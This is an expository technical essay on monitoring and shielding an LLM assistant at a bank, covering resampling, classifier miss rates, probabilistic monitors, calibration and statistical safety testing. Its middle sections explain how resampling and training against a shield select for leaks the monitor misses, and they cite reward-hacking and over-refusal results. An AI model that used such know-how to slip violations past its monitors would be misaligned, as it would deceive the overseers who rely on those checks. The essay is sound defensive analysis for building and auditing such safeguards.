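A shield that blocks a draft can ask the assistant for another one, and repeat this until a draft passes. Let p be the share of drafts that break the rule. On each draw, a violating draft passes with probability pb and a harmless one with probability (1 − p)(1 − a). Every other draft leads to a new draw, so only the ratio of these two affects what the assistant finally delivers:

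`share of violations among delivered outputs = pb / (pb + (1 − p)(1 − a))`

With p = 50%, b = 5% and a = 2%, the share of tasks that end in a violation under resampling is 0.025 / 0.515, or 4.9%. If the shield dropped blocked drafts instead, 2.5% of tasks would end in a violation and almost half would have no output. The rate is higher with resampling because it completes those tasks, and each new draft gives the labeller another chance to miss a violation.

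The penalty is much worse for tasks on which nearly every draft breaks the rule:

| Drafts that break the rule (p) | Drop blocked drafts | Draw up to five times | Draw until one passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 4.7% | 4.9% |
| 90% | 4.5% | 16.9% | 31.5% |
| 99% | 5.0% | 22.0% | 83.5% |
| 100% | 5.0% | 22.6% | 100% |

The last three columns show the percentage of tasks that end in a violation. In the bottom row, the assistant never writes a harmless draft, so unlimited resampling is certain to end in a violation, after 20 draws on average.

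Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in programming tasks. They accepted a program once it passed a basic set of tests and used a longer set to check whether it was correct. Models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts went mostly to hard tasks, where a larger share of the passing programs was wrong. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best limit for each of the four models they plotted was five attempts or fewer. The bank could set a similar limit and, once it is reached, send the fixed message that transfers the customer to an employee.

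These figures assume that the labeller's errors on successive drafts are independent. If the drafts are nearly identical, the labeller will tend to catch all of them or none, so drawing again adds less risk. In the bottom row, identical errors would keep the chance of a violation at 5% for any number of draws. The correlation that undermines voting therefore makes resampling safer. But the bank can't rely on it, because an assistant that has to find an acceptable draft will usually vary what it writes.

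### Why the old miss rate stops applying

The formula uses the miss rate for the drafts the assistant writes, which may differ from the rate for ordinary email. Suppose the classifier misses 1% of a common kind of leak, which makes up 95% of leaks in ordinary email, and 81% of a rare kind, which makes up the other 5%. Its miss rate in a test on ordinary email is then 5%. If the assistant revises each blocked draft, and the revisions make the two kinds of leak equally common, the miss rate rises to 41% even though the classifier hasn't changed.

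The labeller's miss rate is 100% among leaks that reach a customer's inbox, because the shield has removed the leaks the labeller caught. A search strengthens this selection by producing more drafts for the labeller to sort.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put a limit on the effect for systems that average several judges' scores and pick the best of K candidates. The winner's score tends to exceed its true quality, because picking the highest score also picks out lucky errors. If the errors have thin enough tails, then on average:

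`overstatement ≤ average offset + √(2v log K)`

Here v bounds the spread of the judges' average error. The average offset applies equally to every candidate, so it doesn't affect which one wins. The second term grows slowly, roughly doubling from 5 candidates to 500, but the bound assumes that v still bounds this spread for the candidates being searched. If the search adapts to earlier scores, the assumption must hold given all the information gathered so far, which is hard to establish for an assistant that revises its drafts.

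Averaging reduces the part of v that comes from judges' separate mistakes, but not the part that comes from mistakes they share. Afrin and Shihab prove that no one can detect shared mistakes from the scores alone. If every judge rates a draft 0.2 too safe, the scores are the same as if all the judges were right about a draft that really was 0.2 safer. The bank needs information from outside the panel to tell these two cases apart.

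### Training an agent against its shield

The selection can also continue across sessions. Suppose the bank trains its assistant by rewarding completed tasks, and a blocked output earns nothing. At the start, 80% of outputs comply with Rule 1, 19% are leaks that the labeller catches, and 1% are leaks that it misses, so it misses 5% of leaks. Compliant outputs complete the task 60% of the time, while missed leaks complete it 90% of the time because they give the recipient more information. In a crude model of training, each round multiplies each behaviour's frequency by its average reward, then rescales the frequencies to total 100%.

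| Behaviour | Share at the start | Average reward | Share after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies | 80% | 0.6 | 58% |
| Leak that the labeller catches | 19% | 0 | 0% |
| Leak that the labeller misses | 1% | 0.9 | 42% |

Real training is slower and messier, but it moves in the same direction. The assistant doesn't need to know that a shield exists or intend to deceive anyone. The bank's records would look excellent because blocks would fall from 19% of outputs to none, even as leaks rose from 1% to 42%. A falling alarm rate is therefore weak evidence that an assistant trained this way has become safer.

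The result depends on missed leaks earning more than compliance. If both earned 0.6, training would remove the leaks that the labeller catches and leave the ones it misses at about 1%. Rule 1 probably gets in the way of some tasks, since otherwise the bank would have had no reason to consider Rule 3.

Experiments on related systems are consistent with this. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the reward from a group of evaluators kept rising late in training while true accuracy on maths problems fell. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that using a group of reward models reduces this exploitation of the reward but doesn't eliminate it, because the models share error patterns.

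The bank could also train against its shield by accident. If staff fine-tune the assistant only on sessions that passed the shield, the training data contain every leak the labeller missed and none that it caught. Choosing between two versions of the assistant by counting alarms has a similar effect, because it favours the version whose leaks are harder to detect.

### Repairs and their limits

One remedy is to train the assistant against one classifier and deploy it under another. The second classifier can then catch leaks that only the first one misses. If both have a miss rate b and their errors have a correlation ρ, the chance that the second misses a leak that the first has missed is:

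`b + ρ(1 − b)`

If b = 5% and the correlation is 0.56, as it is between the three leading models, the second classifier would miss 58% of those leaks. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open-weight ones, which would lower that to about 12%. A weaker classifier with different errors can therefore be a better second check than another strong one. But these correlations come from ordinary test questions, and training may concentrate on the cases where both classifiers fail. Using different training runs only partly separates the classifiers' errors. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models with separate pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, worked better together than models that differed only in their final fine-tuning.

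The separation also lasts only as long as the bank never uses the deployment classifier to make choices about the assistant. If staff use its alarms to pick a version or filter training data, they also select for behavior that this classifier doesn't flag, including violations it misses. Resampling under the deployed shield has the same effect within a single task.

Giving each labeller different information addresses the causes of shared error more directly. One labeller could read the email, while another checks its numbers against the bank's customer records and looks up what information the recipient already has. The second could catch an email that mentions "Customer 48213" and is addressed to a debt collector who has the customer list. Changing only the model family or the prompt is less promising, since Hossain and colleagues found substantial correlation across both.

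Giving labellers different information doesn't help when a term's meaning is unsettled, because two labellers with all the facts can still apply the wrong definition of `procedure`. The bank also has no database that shows whether a question about poisons is an uplift request. It could make labellers differ by hiding part of the conversation from each, but that usually lowers accuracy. Zhang and Martinez cite a loss of 5 to 18 percentage points when judges worked without the reference answer.

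The bank can also measure the miss rate again on the emails the shielded assistant sends. Staff have to read a random sample of the emails that passed, because reading only the blocked ones reveals false alarms but no misses. In the training example, 300 passed emails would contain about 4 leaks before training and about 126 after ten rounds, so staff would quickly notice the change.

A language model would be a poor substitute for these readers if it shared the labeller's blind spots. Suppose the labeller and the model that writes the answer key each miss 10% of leaks, with a correlation of 0.56, and the key contains no false alarms. The labeller would appear to miss only 4.4% of leaks, because the key would omit most of the leaks the labeller missed. Afrin and Shihab propose two outside checks that work in different ways, such as an exact test and a separate judge, so that errors in one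 check aren't mistaken for errors shared by the whole panel.

Measuring again updates the number but doesn't stop any leaks. The new number describes one assistant under one shield, and retraining either, or allowing more draws per task, can make it outdated too.

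## Can the monitor reason with probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels?

So far the labeller has output only yes or no. Most classifiers compute a score between 0 and 1, and software turns the score into a label by comparing it with a threshold. The monitor receives only the label, so with a threshold of 0.5, scores of 0.51 and 0.99 have the same effect on the verdict.

### What a threshold discards

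Rule 3 allows personal data to leave the bank only after consent. In one session, the labeller scores `consent` at 0.9 on turn 1, at 0.2 on turn 4 and at 0 on every other turn. On turn 5 the assistant sends an external email that scores 0.7 for `personal_data`. With a threshold of 0.5, consent holds from turn 1 on, and the monitor reports no violation.

The bank needs two premises to turn these scores into the chance of a violation. The scores must be calibrated, which means that they match frequencies: of all messages scored 0.9 for consent, about 90% really give it. The facts behind the three scores must also be independent of one another. The email breaks the rule if it contains personal data and the customer consented on neither turn, so the chance is:

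`0.7 × (1 − 0.9) × (1 − 0.2) = 5.6%`

The threshold gives the same verdict at very different levels of risk. If consent scored 0.55 on turn 1 and 0 afterwards, and the email scored 0.95 for personal data, the chance of a violation would be 0.95 × 0.45, or about 43%, but the monitor would still report none. Risk can also accumulate across emails. If ten external emails each score 0.45 for personal data in a session without consent, all fall below the threshold. Assuming independence, the chance that at least one breaks the rule is 1 − 0.55^10, or 99.7%.

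Without assuming the three conditions are independent, the bank can only give a range for the chance of a violation. The chance is at most 10%, because the three conditions can't hold together more often than the rarest one, missing consent on turn 1. It could be zero, because the 10% of cases without consent on turn 1 might all fall among the 30% where the email contains no personal data.

With a probability, the bank can weigh the harm of a leak against that of a needless block. If a leak is 50 times as bad, the shield should block whenever the chance of a violation exceeds 1 in 51, or about 2%. At 5.6%, it should block the email that the thresholded labels allowed. A range from 0 to 10% includes values on both sides of 2%, so it doesn't determine whether to block. The sensible response is to ask the customer again, which takes one message.

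### A third value for doubtful labels

The labeller could also decline to answer when a score falls in the middle. Suppose the bank counts scores above 0.95 as true and scores below 0.05 as false, and marks everything in between as unknown. The logician Stephen Kleene gave the usual rules for combining such values:

- `not p` is unknown if p is unknown.
- `p and q` is false if either part is false, true if both are true, and otherwise unknown.
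- `p or q` is true if either part is true, false if both are false, and otherwise unknown.

"Always" works like "and" applied across the steps, while "eventually" and "once" work like "or". In 1999, Glenn Bruns and Patrice Godefroid applied three-valued logic to temporal formulas to check programs whose states are only partly known.

In the session above, both consent scores and the personal-data score fall in the middle band, so the verdict on Rule 3 at turn 5 is unknown. Only another look at the old messages can settle it. "Undecided" instead means that later steps could still change the verdict, so waiting can settle it.

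For rules in which each proposition has a single polarity, like the bank's three, an engineer can get the same result by running two ordinary monitors. One replaces every unknown label with the value that makes the formula harder to satisfy, such as personal data present and consent absent, and the other uses the opposite values. Every other way of filling in the unknowns gives a result between these two. If both monitors return the same verdict, that verdict is the result. Otherwise, the result is unknown.

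Kleene's rules can lose information when a proposition appears both negated and unnegated in a policy. Suppose the assistant must file emails with personal data in one archive and all other emails in another, and it files an email in neither. It has broken the policy whatever the email contains. But if `personal_data` is unknown, Kleene's rules evaluate both halves of the policy as unknown, and therefore the whole policy as unknown. The monitor would have to try both values of the label to find the violation.

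The larger problem is that even a low rate of unknown labels can affect most long sessions. If 2% of harmless messages independently get an unknown label for `uplift_request`, 87% of harmless 100-message sessions contain at least one. Under Rule 2, the monitor then can't rule out an earlier uplift request for the rest of the session. A shield that blocks procedures in this state behaves as if the threshold were 0.05, and one that allows them behaves as if it were 0.95. The unknown label therefore helps only if it triggers another step, such as a second reading by an employee or a slower model. Ferrando observed in 2025 that monitoring with imperfect information had been studied in logic and automata theory, but that nobody had used language models to resolve the uncertainty. He proposed doing so while keeping enforcement formal and returning to ordinary monitoring when the model's suggestions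 can't be verified.

### Tracking a distribution over the monitor's states

Instead of one stored value, the monitor can keep a probability for each state it might be in. Rule 3 needs three states: no consent yet, consent given, and violated. At each step, the monitor considers every old state and every combination of labels, and moves the corresponding share of probability to the state that follows:

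`new P(state) = sum of old P(previous state) × P(labels), over all pairs that lead to the state`

| Turn | Scores | No consent yet | Consent given | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | consent 0.9 | 10% | 90% | 0% |
| 4 | consent 0.2 | 8% | 92% | 0% |
| 5 | personal_data 0.7, external email | 2.4% | 92% | 5.6% |

The last row reproduces the 5.6% and needs only three stored numbers, however long the session is.

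In *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied this method for agents that learn by trial and error. A reward machine is a small state machine that takes propositions as input and outputs rewards. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) defines one with an accepting state for success and a rejecting state for unrecoverable failure, which correspond closely to "satisfied" and "violated". Li and colleagues found a serious fault in the calculation in the table, which they call independent belief updating.

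Their example is a mining robot that can't reliably tell gold from iron pyrite. It digs in a cell that it believes has a 30% chance of holding gold. If it treats repeated digs in that cell as independent, its belief that it has gold rises to 51% after the second dig and to 1 − 0.7^k after k digs. The chance should stay at 30%, because either every dig there yields gold or none does.

The bank's assistant could make the same mistake with consent. Suppose a customer replies "whatever you think best" to ten questions in a row, and the labeller scores each reply 0.2. If the monitor treats the replies as independent, it calculates the chance of consent as 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. But if the phrase either counts as consent every time or never does, the chance is still 20%. For an email that scores 0.7 for personal data, the monitor would then report a 7.5% chance of a violation when the correct figure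 is 56%. Here the mistake understates the risk, while for `uplift_request` the same arithmetic would lead to needless restrictions.

Li and colleagues saw such failures in simulated environments. A cleaning robot had to make sure that a kitchen was clean before leaving the house, but couldn't see the kitchen from the foyer. With independent updating, it often stayed in the foyer while its belief that the chores were done slowly rose. Thresholded labels led to a different failure, in which a simulated car with only a forward-facing camera often reversed through a red light because its labeller couldn't detect the light's colour and its monitor couldn't represent that uncertainty.

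Their remedy is a neural network that reads the whole history and directly estimates which state the machine is in. They trained it on 2,000 episodes per environment, labelled with the true states, and the resulting agents did about as well as agents that received the true labels. They also proved that when the agent can't observe everything, an ideal network of this kind gives the correct distribution over states, while no labeller makes independent updating correct in every case.

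The bank's equivalent would be a model that estimates, from the conversation, the chance that the customer has consented by now. The bank would need many sessions labelled with the monitor's true state, and Li and colleagues warn that training data may contain too few of the rare transitions. Real uplift requests are surely among those. A new rule would also require a new model. The bigger drawback is that a neural network would replace the part of the system that tracks earlier events, which is the part the soundness proof covered.

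An engineer can instead model the lasting fact separately. In a hidden Markov model, an unobserved state changes and produces observations with known probabilities, and Bayes' rule updates the estimate of that state after each observation. Scott Stoller and colleagues used such a model in 2011 to estimate the chance that a program satisfied a temporal property when the record of its run had gaps.

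Suppose that one customer in 1,000 wants weapons uplift and asks for it in every message. The labeller flags 80% of this customer's messages and 1% of everyone else's, so each flag multiplies the odds that a customer wants uplift by 80. The probability is 7.4% after one flag and about 86% after two in a row, so the bank could wait for the second flag before restricting the session. But a harmless customer who has triggered one flag may be more likely to trigger the next, as someone asking repeatedly about garden chemicals might. If the chance of that next flag is 30%, the probability that a customer with two flags wants uplift is only 18%. How well the filter handles dependence between messages therefore depends on how accurately the engineer has described it.

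### Forecasting verdicts from a confusion matrix

Before it deploys the assistant, the bank may also want to know how often the whole system of labeller, monitor and shield will fail. In *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021) address this question for machines that act on a classifier's output. They start from a confusion matrix, which records how often each true class receives each label. For a single proposition, the matrix reduces to the miss rate and the false-alarm rate.

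They fix the true state of the surroundings and combine the matrix with the controller, which determines what the machine does after each label. The result is a Markov chain, a set of states with a fixed probability for each move between them. Existing model checkers such as PRISM and Storm can then compute the exact probability that the chain satisfies a temporal formula, and have analysed chains with billions of states. If the engineer also knows how common each true state is, they can average the results, weighted by those frequencies, to get the overall probability.

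The chain is most useful when the assistant reacts to the labels. Take a customer who refuses to share her data, and an assistant that tries to email it anyway under Rule 3. Each attempt has a 5% chance of getting past the personal-data label. If the shield blocks the email, the assistant asks for consent and she refuses. The labeller has a 1% chance of reading the refusal as consent, in which case the next attempt succeeds. Otherwise the assistant gives up half the time and tries again half the time. The chance L of an eventual leak appears on both sides of the equation:

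`L = 0.05 + 0.95 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.5 × L)`

Solving it gives L = 11%, more than twice the miss rate for one email. A bank that looked only at the confusion matrix would have overlooked the effect of the retries.

The figure is an average over many sessions with the same true facts and does not describe the individual session an employee sees. Like the earlier resampling figures, it assumes that the labeller's errors on successive attempts are independent.

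### Rules that take probabilities as input

Probabilistic logic programs combine uncertain facts with ordinary rules. In ProbLog, the best-known such language, an engineer can write that there is an obstacle ahead with probability 0.8, and that accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9. The program then calculates that accelerating is safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (Yang, Marra et al., 2023) gives this example and uses the method to build a shield, in which neural networks supply the probabilities of the facts.

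Their shield doesn't forbid actions. It makes safer ones more likely:

`new chance of an action = old chance × its probability of being safe / average safety`

Here is how that would work for the bank, with invented numbers.

| Action | Old chance | Probability of being safe | New chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email the full details | 60% | 30% | 33% |
| Send the email without them | 30% | 90% | 49% |
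| Ask for consent first | 10% | 100% | 18% |

The average safety rises from 55% to 72%. Yang and colleagues prove that the average can never fall. The new average is the mean of the squared safety values divided by the mean of the original values, and the mean of the squares is never smaller than the square of the mean.

That guarantee is only relative to the assistant's behavior before reweighting, and it holds only under the probabilities in the program. In the example, the assistant still emails the full details a third of the time, so reweighting alone is too weak for a rule that the bank must not break. A plain shield that blocked every action with a safety below 50% would raise the average safety to 92.5%.

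Yang and colleagues therefore also penalise unsafe behaviour during training. They tested the combination in three simple games, using sensors that were more than 99% accurate. Their agents broke the safety rules 24.5% less often than agents with a yes-or-no shield, and Yang and colleagues conclude that rounding the sensor values to 0 or 1 is harmful. But the difference was about the same (25.7%) with perfect sensors, whose values are already 0 or 1, so most of the improvement may come from the training method.

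The method also depends on which facts the engineer includes. In a car-racing game, the sensors reported where the grass was but not how fast the car was sliding towards it. The yes-or-no shield caused 18% more violations than no shield, even with perfect sensors. ProbLog also treats its basic facts as independent unless a rule links them, so the mining robot's mistake can recur with this method.

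Looking further ahead takes much more computation. In one game, a program that considered one step compiled to a structure of size 116 and took 0.01 seconds to evaluate. With four steps, the size was 373,676 and evaluation took 27 seconds. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) adds that rules about several future steps may be cumbersome to write down exactly. The bank's Rule 3 avoids this problem because it concerns the past, which the monitor can summarise in three numbers.

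*PL-Guard* (Chatterji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to language models. The system prompts a model to judge whether each proposition is true of a request and its reply, then takes the probabilities the model assigns to "True" and "False" as the next word and rescales them to add up to 1. ProbLog combines these into a probability for each rule. If a rule about harmful help exceeds 0.5, the system prompts the assistant to refuse or rewrite its reply. If a rule about needless refusal exceeds 0.5, the system prompts it to give a helpful answer.

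They tested it on XSTest, a set of 200 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones, many of which only sound dangerous.

| Method | Harmful help on unsafe requests | Refusals of safe requests |
|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 22.0% | 2.0% |
| Written policy in the prompt | 0.0% | 33.2% |
| Language model as judge | 6.0% | 5.2% |
| PL-Guard | 0.5% | 14.4% |

Compared with the judge, PL-Guard stopped 11 more harmful replies and refused 23 more harmless requests, as graded by another language model. Chatterji and colleagues didn't run the same rules on yes-or-no labels, so we can't tell whether the probabilities helped. The gain could come from asking several narrow questions instead of one broad one. Going from 4 propositions to 16 cut harmful help from 2.0% to 0.5%, and going to 24 brought no further gain.

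One of their published examples shows the effect of assuming independence. The model gave a 6.0% chance that a request for someone else's official record was harmful, and a 10.7% chance that the reply contained harmful instructions. ProbLog multiplied the two and reported a 0.6% chance of harmful help. But replies with harmful instructions mostly follow harmful requests, so the true chance of both could be as high as 6.0%. The system let the reply through, and would have done so with either figure, since both are far below the threshold. The error therefore came from the labels, although Chatterji and colleagues point out that the reply, which directed the user to the proper government office, was arguably harmless.

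PL-Guard also acts only on the rule with the highest probability, because under a detailed policy many low probabilities could combine into a high total. For example, eight unrelated rules at 10% each would give a 57% chance that at least one applies, which is above the threshold. This approach makes sense only if the scores are not both calibrated and independent. If they were, 57% would be correct and the highest probability alone would understate the risk.

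*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) uses probability to reflect how much each rule matters, not how certain each label is. The system extracts temporal rules from policy documents, uses a set of tools to label each proposition true or false, and learns a weight for each rule from examples of safe and unsafe behaviour. If an action breaks one rule with weight 2 and changes nothing else, the model treats the situation without the action as e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the one with it. This ratio would be the same whether the consent label behind it had scored 0.51 or 0.99.

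ShieldAgent identified 90.1% of the broken rules on its own benchmark of web agents, with a false-alarm rate of 4.8%. These figures support using explicit rules, but they don't show whether a monitor should account for uncertainty in its labels. Chen and colleagues designed ShieldAgent to compare the probabilities with and without an action, rather than compare the action's probability with a fixed threshold, because such absolute values tend to be unstable.

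### "Always" as a verdict on accumulated evidence

A score of 0.5 can mean that the evidence is evenly balanced or that there is none. Herd, Kelly and Stolle (2026), in *Temporal Monitoring of Agent Beliefs Under Uncertainty with Subjective LTL*, keep the two apart by giving each proposition three numbers that add up to 1: belief, disbelief and uncertainty. With r observations in favour and s against, the usual formulas are:

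`belief = r / (r + s + 2)`
`disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)`
`uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)`

With no observations, the uncertainty is 1. With 49 observations for the proposition and 49 against it, belief and disbelief are both 0.49 and the uncertainty is 0.02. A fourth number, the base rate, determines how much of the uncertainty counts towards the proposition. With a base rate of 0.5, both cases have an expected probability of 0.5, but only the case with no observations needs more evidence.

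The temporal operators then need new definitions. Herd and colleagues depart from ordinary temporal logic by treating successive observations as evidence about a single lasting hypothesis, such as "there is an obstacle ahead". In their definition, "always p" means that the accumulated evidence keeps supporting p, not that p holds at every step.

For Rule 1, this would change the policy. Suppose the assistant sends 80 external emails, one of which gives a stranger a customer's account number. The labeller correctly finds personal data in that email alone, and the monitor simply adds up the observations. Belief in "no email contains personal data" ends at 79/82, or 96%, and disbelief at about 1%. The monitor has treated the email as a small exception to a lasting hypothesis, whereas under ordinary "always" it would be a permanent violation.

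The verdict also depends on how the engineer combines the evidence. Herd and colleagues constructed an artificial trace of 80 steps in which belief in "the situation is safe" was high, dropped suddenly and recovered. "Always safe" passed under two of the three methods they tried and failed under the third. They consider this choice useful to the engineer, since a tolerant method can prevent a brief camera misreading from changing the verdict. They tested only on artificial traces.

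Subjective LTL therefore suits facts that persist, such as whether a customer is trying to build a weapon or whether a labeller is still working properly, but it fits poorly when a single event breaks the rule. It also has no "until" operator yet, which the forward-looking version of Rule 3 needs. Herd and colleagues mention an alternative interpretation that treats each observation as a separate uncertain event. This would be closer to what the bank wants, but they don't develop it.

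### Doubt about labels and doubt about the future

Even with an exact record of what has happened, a monitor may be unable to predict what an agent will do next. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of each possible next step. It records many runs of the agent, describes every moment by a set of yes-or-no propositions, and counts how often one description follows another. In the paper's household example, the agent was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and the stove was on in the next state 31 of those times, so the estimated chance of that change is about 17%.

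The counts form a Markov chain. While the agent is running, the system computes the chance that the agent will stay safe from its current state onwards, and intervenes if that chance falls below a threshold. The intervention can be mild, such as a warning in the agent's prompt. In household tasks, warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% while the agent kept about 80% of its original task completion. Stopping the agent instead reduced unsafe behaviour by 94% but left more tasks unfinished.

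ProbGuard's Markov chain assigns probabilities to behaviour but treats every label as correct. If the labeller mistakes a customer's refusal for consent, ProbGuard forecasts the rest of the session as if the customer had consented. Badithela and colleagues also use a Markov chain, but its probabilities come from the labeller's errors. A better labeller reduces uncertainty about the labels, while an earlier warning helps with uncertainty about future behaviour.

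A monitor could combine the two. After turn 4 in the bank's session, there was an 8% chance that the customer had not consented. If sessions like hers lead to an external email with personal data 30% of the time, and this doesn't depend on whether she consented, the chance of a future violation is 0.08 × 0.3, or 2.4%. The 8% and the 30% both need evidence. Wang and colleagues can state how many runs a chain needs for a statistical guarantee, but they learned each of their driving-scenario chains from 30 runs, far fewer than that requires.

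### Are the scores calibrated?

Every calculation with label probabilities assumes that propositions scored 0.9 are true 90% of the time. Chatterji and colleagues say that PL-Guard's scores "are not calibrated". The probability that a model will write "True" next need not match how often the proposition is true.

The result can be sensitive to such errors. If messages that score 0.9 for consent actually give consent only 60% of the time, the chance of a violation in the bank's session is 22%, not 5.6%. Errors in very small scores matter even more under Rule 2, though few people would notice the difference between 0.1% and 1% on a single message. If each of a hundred messages has a 0.1% chance of being an uplift request, the chance that at least one is an uplift request is 9.5%, assuming independence. If the true chance is 1% each, it is 63%.

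A well-calibrated score can become miscalibrated when the traffic changes. Suppose that 5% of outgoing emails contain personal data, and that 70% of those scored 0.7 do. The bank then uses the same classifier in a department where only 0.5% of emails contain personal data. If emails of each kind look the same as before, the odds that an email with a given score contains personal data fall by a factor of about ten, and only 18% of emails scored 0.7 contain it.

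The usual fix is to collect labelled examples and adjust the scores until they match the observed frequencies. Chatterji and colleagues suggest this for PL-Guard, with separate adjustments for high-risk propositions. Temperature scaling, a common technique, stretches or compresses all the scores by the same factor. That can correct general overconfidence, but it leaves the ranking unchanged, so the request for an official record would still rank among the least suspicious in the set.

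Some scores cannot be checked against how often a proposition is true. A score of 0.6 for "Customer 48213 finds the new app confusing" could mean that 60% of recipients have the list linking the number to a name, which staff can check. But a score of 0.6 for `procedure` might mean only that six in ten readers would call the text a procedure. When the meaning of the term is unsettled, more evidence will not show which readers were right, and the resulting "chance of a violation" partly measures disagreement among readers.

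Calibration of each score also doesn't establish how the scores combine. The mining robot's 30% could be accurate for each cell and still lead to a wrong belief after several digs. Leading models' errors have been measured to be correlated, which suggests that independence isn't a safe assumption even when the scores come from several models. Expected counts can still be calculated, because expected values add whether or not the cases are independent. If ten emails each have a calibrated 45% chance of containing personal data, the expected number that do is 4.5. The bank can therefore use calibrated scores alone to estimate how many emails break Rule 1, but not how many sessions contain at least one such email.

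Staff can test calibration and dependence together by checking the final probability instead of the individual scores. They would read sessions to which the monitor assigned about a 5.6% chance of violating Rule 3. Out of 1,000 such sessions, about 56 should contain a violation. If staff find 90, the monitor's figure is too low, because its scores are miscalibrated or because it wrongly multiplied them as if they were independent. The bank could correct the figure directly, or use conformal methods, which don't require the scores to be probabilities, to set its threshold from whole labelled sessions.

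## Can testing put a number on the guarantee for a whole session?

Staff who read whole sessions to check the monitor's probabilities can also count failures directly. A session fails if the assistant breaks a rule in it and the shield lets the violation through. The bank can try to show, with 95% confidence, that at most a share d of sessions fail, though it can't prove that none ever will.

The 95% describes the test, which a system with a true failure rate above d would pass at most 5% of the time. The claim covers only sessions like those sampled for the bank.

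### The zero-failure rule

In the simplest test, staff draw n sessions at random, read all of them, and pass the system only if none failed. If the true failure rate is d and the sessions are independent, the chance that none fails is (1 − d)^n. For this to be at most 5%:

`n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − d) ≈ 3/d`

For d = 1%, this gives 299 sessions. Kaur (2026) reaches the same number in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* and credits the underlying bound to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. If a model gave no harmful answer to the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a public safety benchmark, the upper bound on its rate of harmful answers to prompts of that kind would be 0.57%.

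The bank's target, from the earlier union bound, is at most 1 wrong label in 100,000, which keeps the chance of any error in a 1,000-label session to at most 1%. Certifying that label error rate takes about 300,000 labels without a mistake. Certifying the 1% session rate directly takes about 300 sessions without a mistake, which also means checking about 300,000 labels.

The session test needs a weaker assumption, though. The zero-failure rule requires independent trials, and labels within a session aren't independent. A thousand labels from one Hindi-speaking customer may provide little more evidence than one. To get 300,000 independent labels, the bank would have to take one from each of 300,000 sessions. If each trial is a whole session instead, the labels within it can depend on one another in any way.

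The session test is also less strict, because it counts a wrong label as a failure only if the label lets a violation through. But it covers more of the system, because a session also fails if a bug in the monitor lets a leak through.

The sessions still have to be independent. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined claims by AI developers that a test had found no failures or almost none. One OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task, and an Anthropic result counted tasks in a test that gave the model 30 attempts at each. Neither number can be used as n in the formula. A "0%" reported without the number of trials is worse, because some trials may have failed.

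A good system can easily fail the test. One with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted level, has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 sessions without a failure. Staff can allow for one failure, but then they need 473 sessions, and they have to choose the number of sessions before they start. They also can't keep submitting new versions until one passes. If they tested 20 versions that each failed in 1% of sessions, the chance that at least one passed would be 64%.

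Some bounds hold at every point in a test, so staff can stop testing at any time. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) uses one to put an upper limit on the chance that the next session fails in a way nobody has seen yet. It checks this bound by repeatedly drawing 3,000 sessions from 4,961 logged ones, for which the right answer is known.

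### When the proposition is rarely true

A 1% bound on failing sessions is almost useless for Rule 2. If one session in 1,000 contains an uplift request, at most 0.1% of sessions can fail, so the system would meet the bound even if the labeller never reported a request and the rule gave no protection. At that rate, a test of 300 sessions has a 74% chance of containing no requests.

Here the bank needs to bound the miss rate, so only real uplift requests count as trials. A bound of 1% requires testing the labeller on about 300 of them without a single miss. With one such request per 1,000 sessions, staff would have to read about 300,000 sessions to find that many. Reading only the flagged sessions would again reveal no misses.

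Staff could feasibly write 300 requests, but the bound would then apply only to the kind of requests that bank employees write. Requests as hard as those in OpenAI's biology test could give a very different result.

Kaur asks how much a clean test should shift belief from a given rate of harm to half that rate. If the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean run of 520 prompts cuts the odds in favour of the higher rate to about 7% of what they were. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, the odds fall only to 77% of what they were. Kaur concludes that for very rare harms no ordinary benchmark of feasible size can provide much evidence of safety.

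More aggressive testing can give stronger evidence than ordinary prompts. In Kaur's invented example, a campaign of attacks succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. If the question is whether the rate of harm is 0.1% or 0.05%, one failed campaign is then as informative as about 4,400 harmless replies to ordinary prompts. But the bank would have to know both success rates, and to learn them it would need systems it already knew to be safe or unsafe.

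### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee attached

The zero-failure rule is for testing a finished system, but the bank also has to set the threshold for `personal_data`. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) describes how to use labelled data to set a threshold that keeps the expected loss below a chosen level.

Assume for now that blocking an email changes nothing else in the session. For Rule 1, the method works like this:

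1. Staff collect n past sessions that ran without a shield, and mark each external email that contains personal data.
2. For each session, they note the lowest score that the classifier gave to any of those emails. The session fails at any threshold above this score, because that email would get through.
3. For each possible threshold, they work out R, the share of the n sessions that fail.
4. They choose the highest threshold, which blocks the fewest emails, at which `(nR + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ d`.

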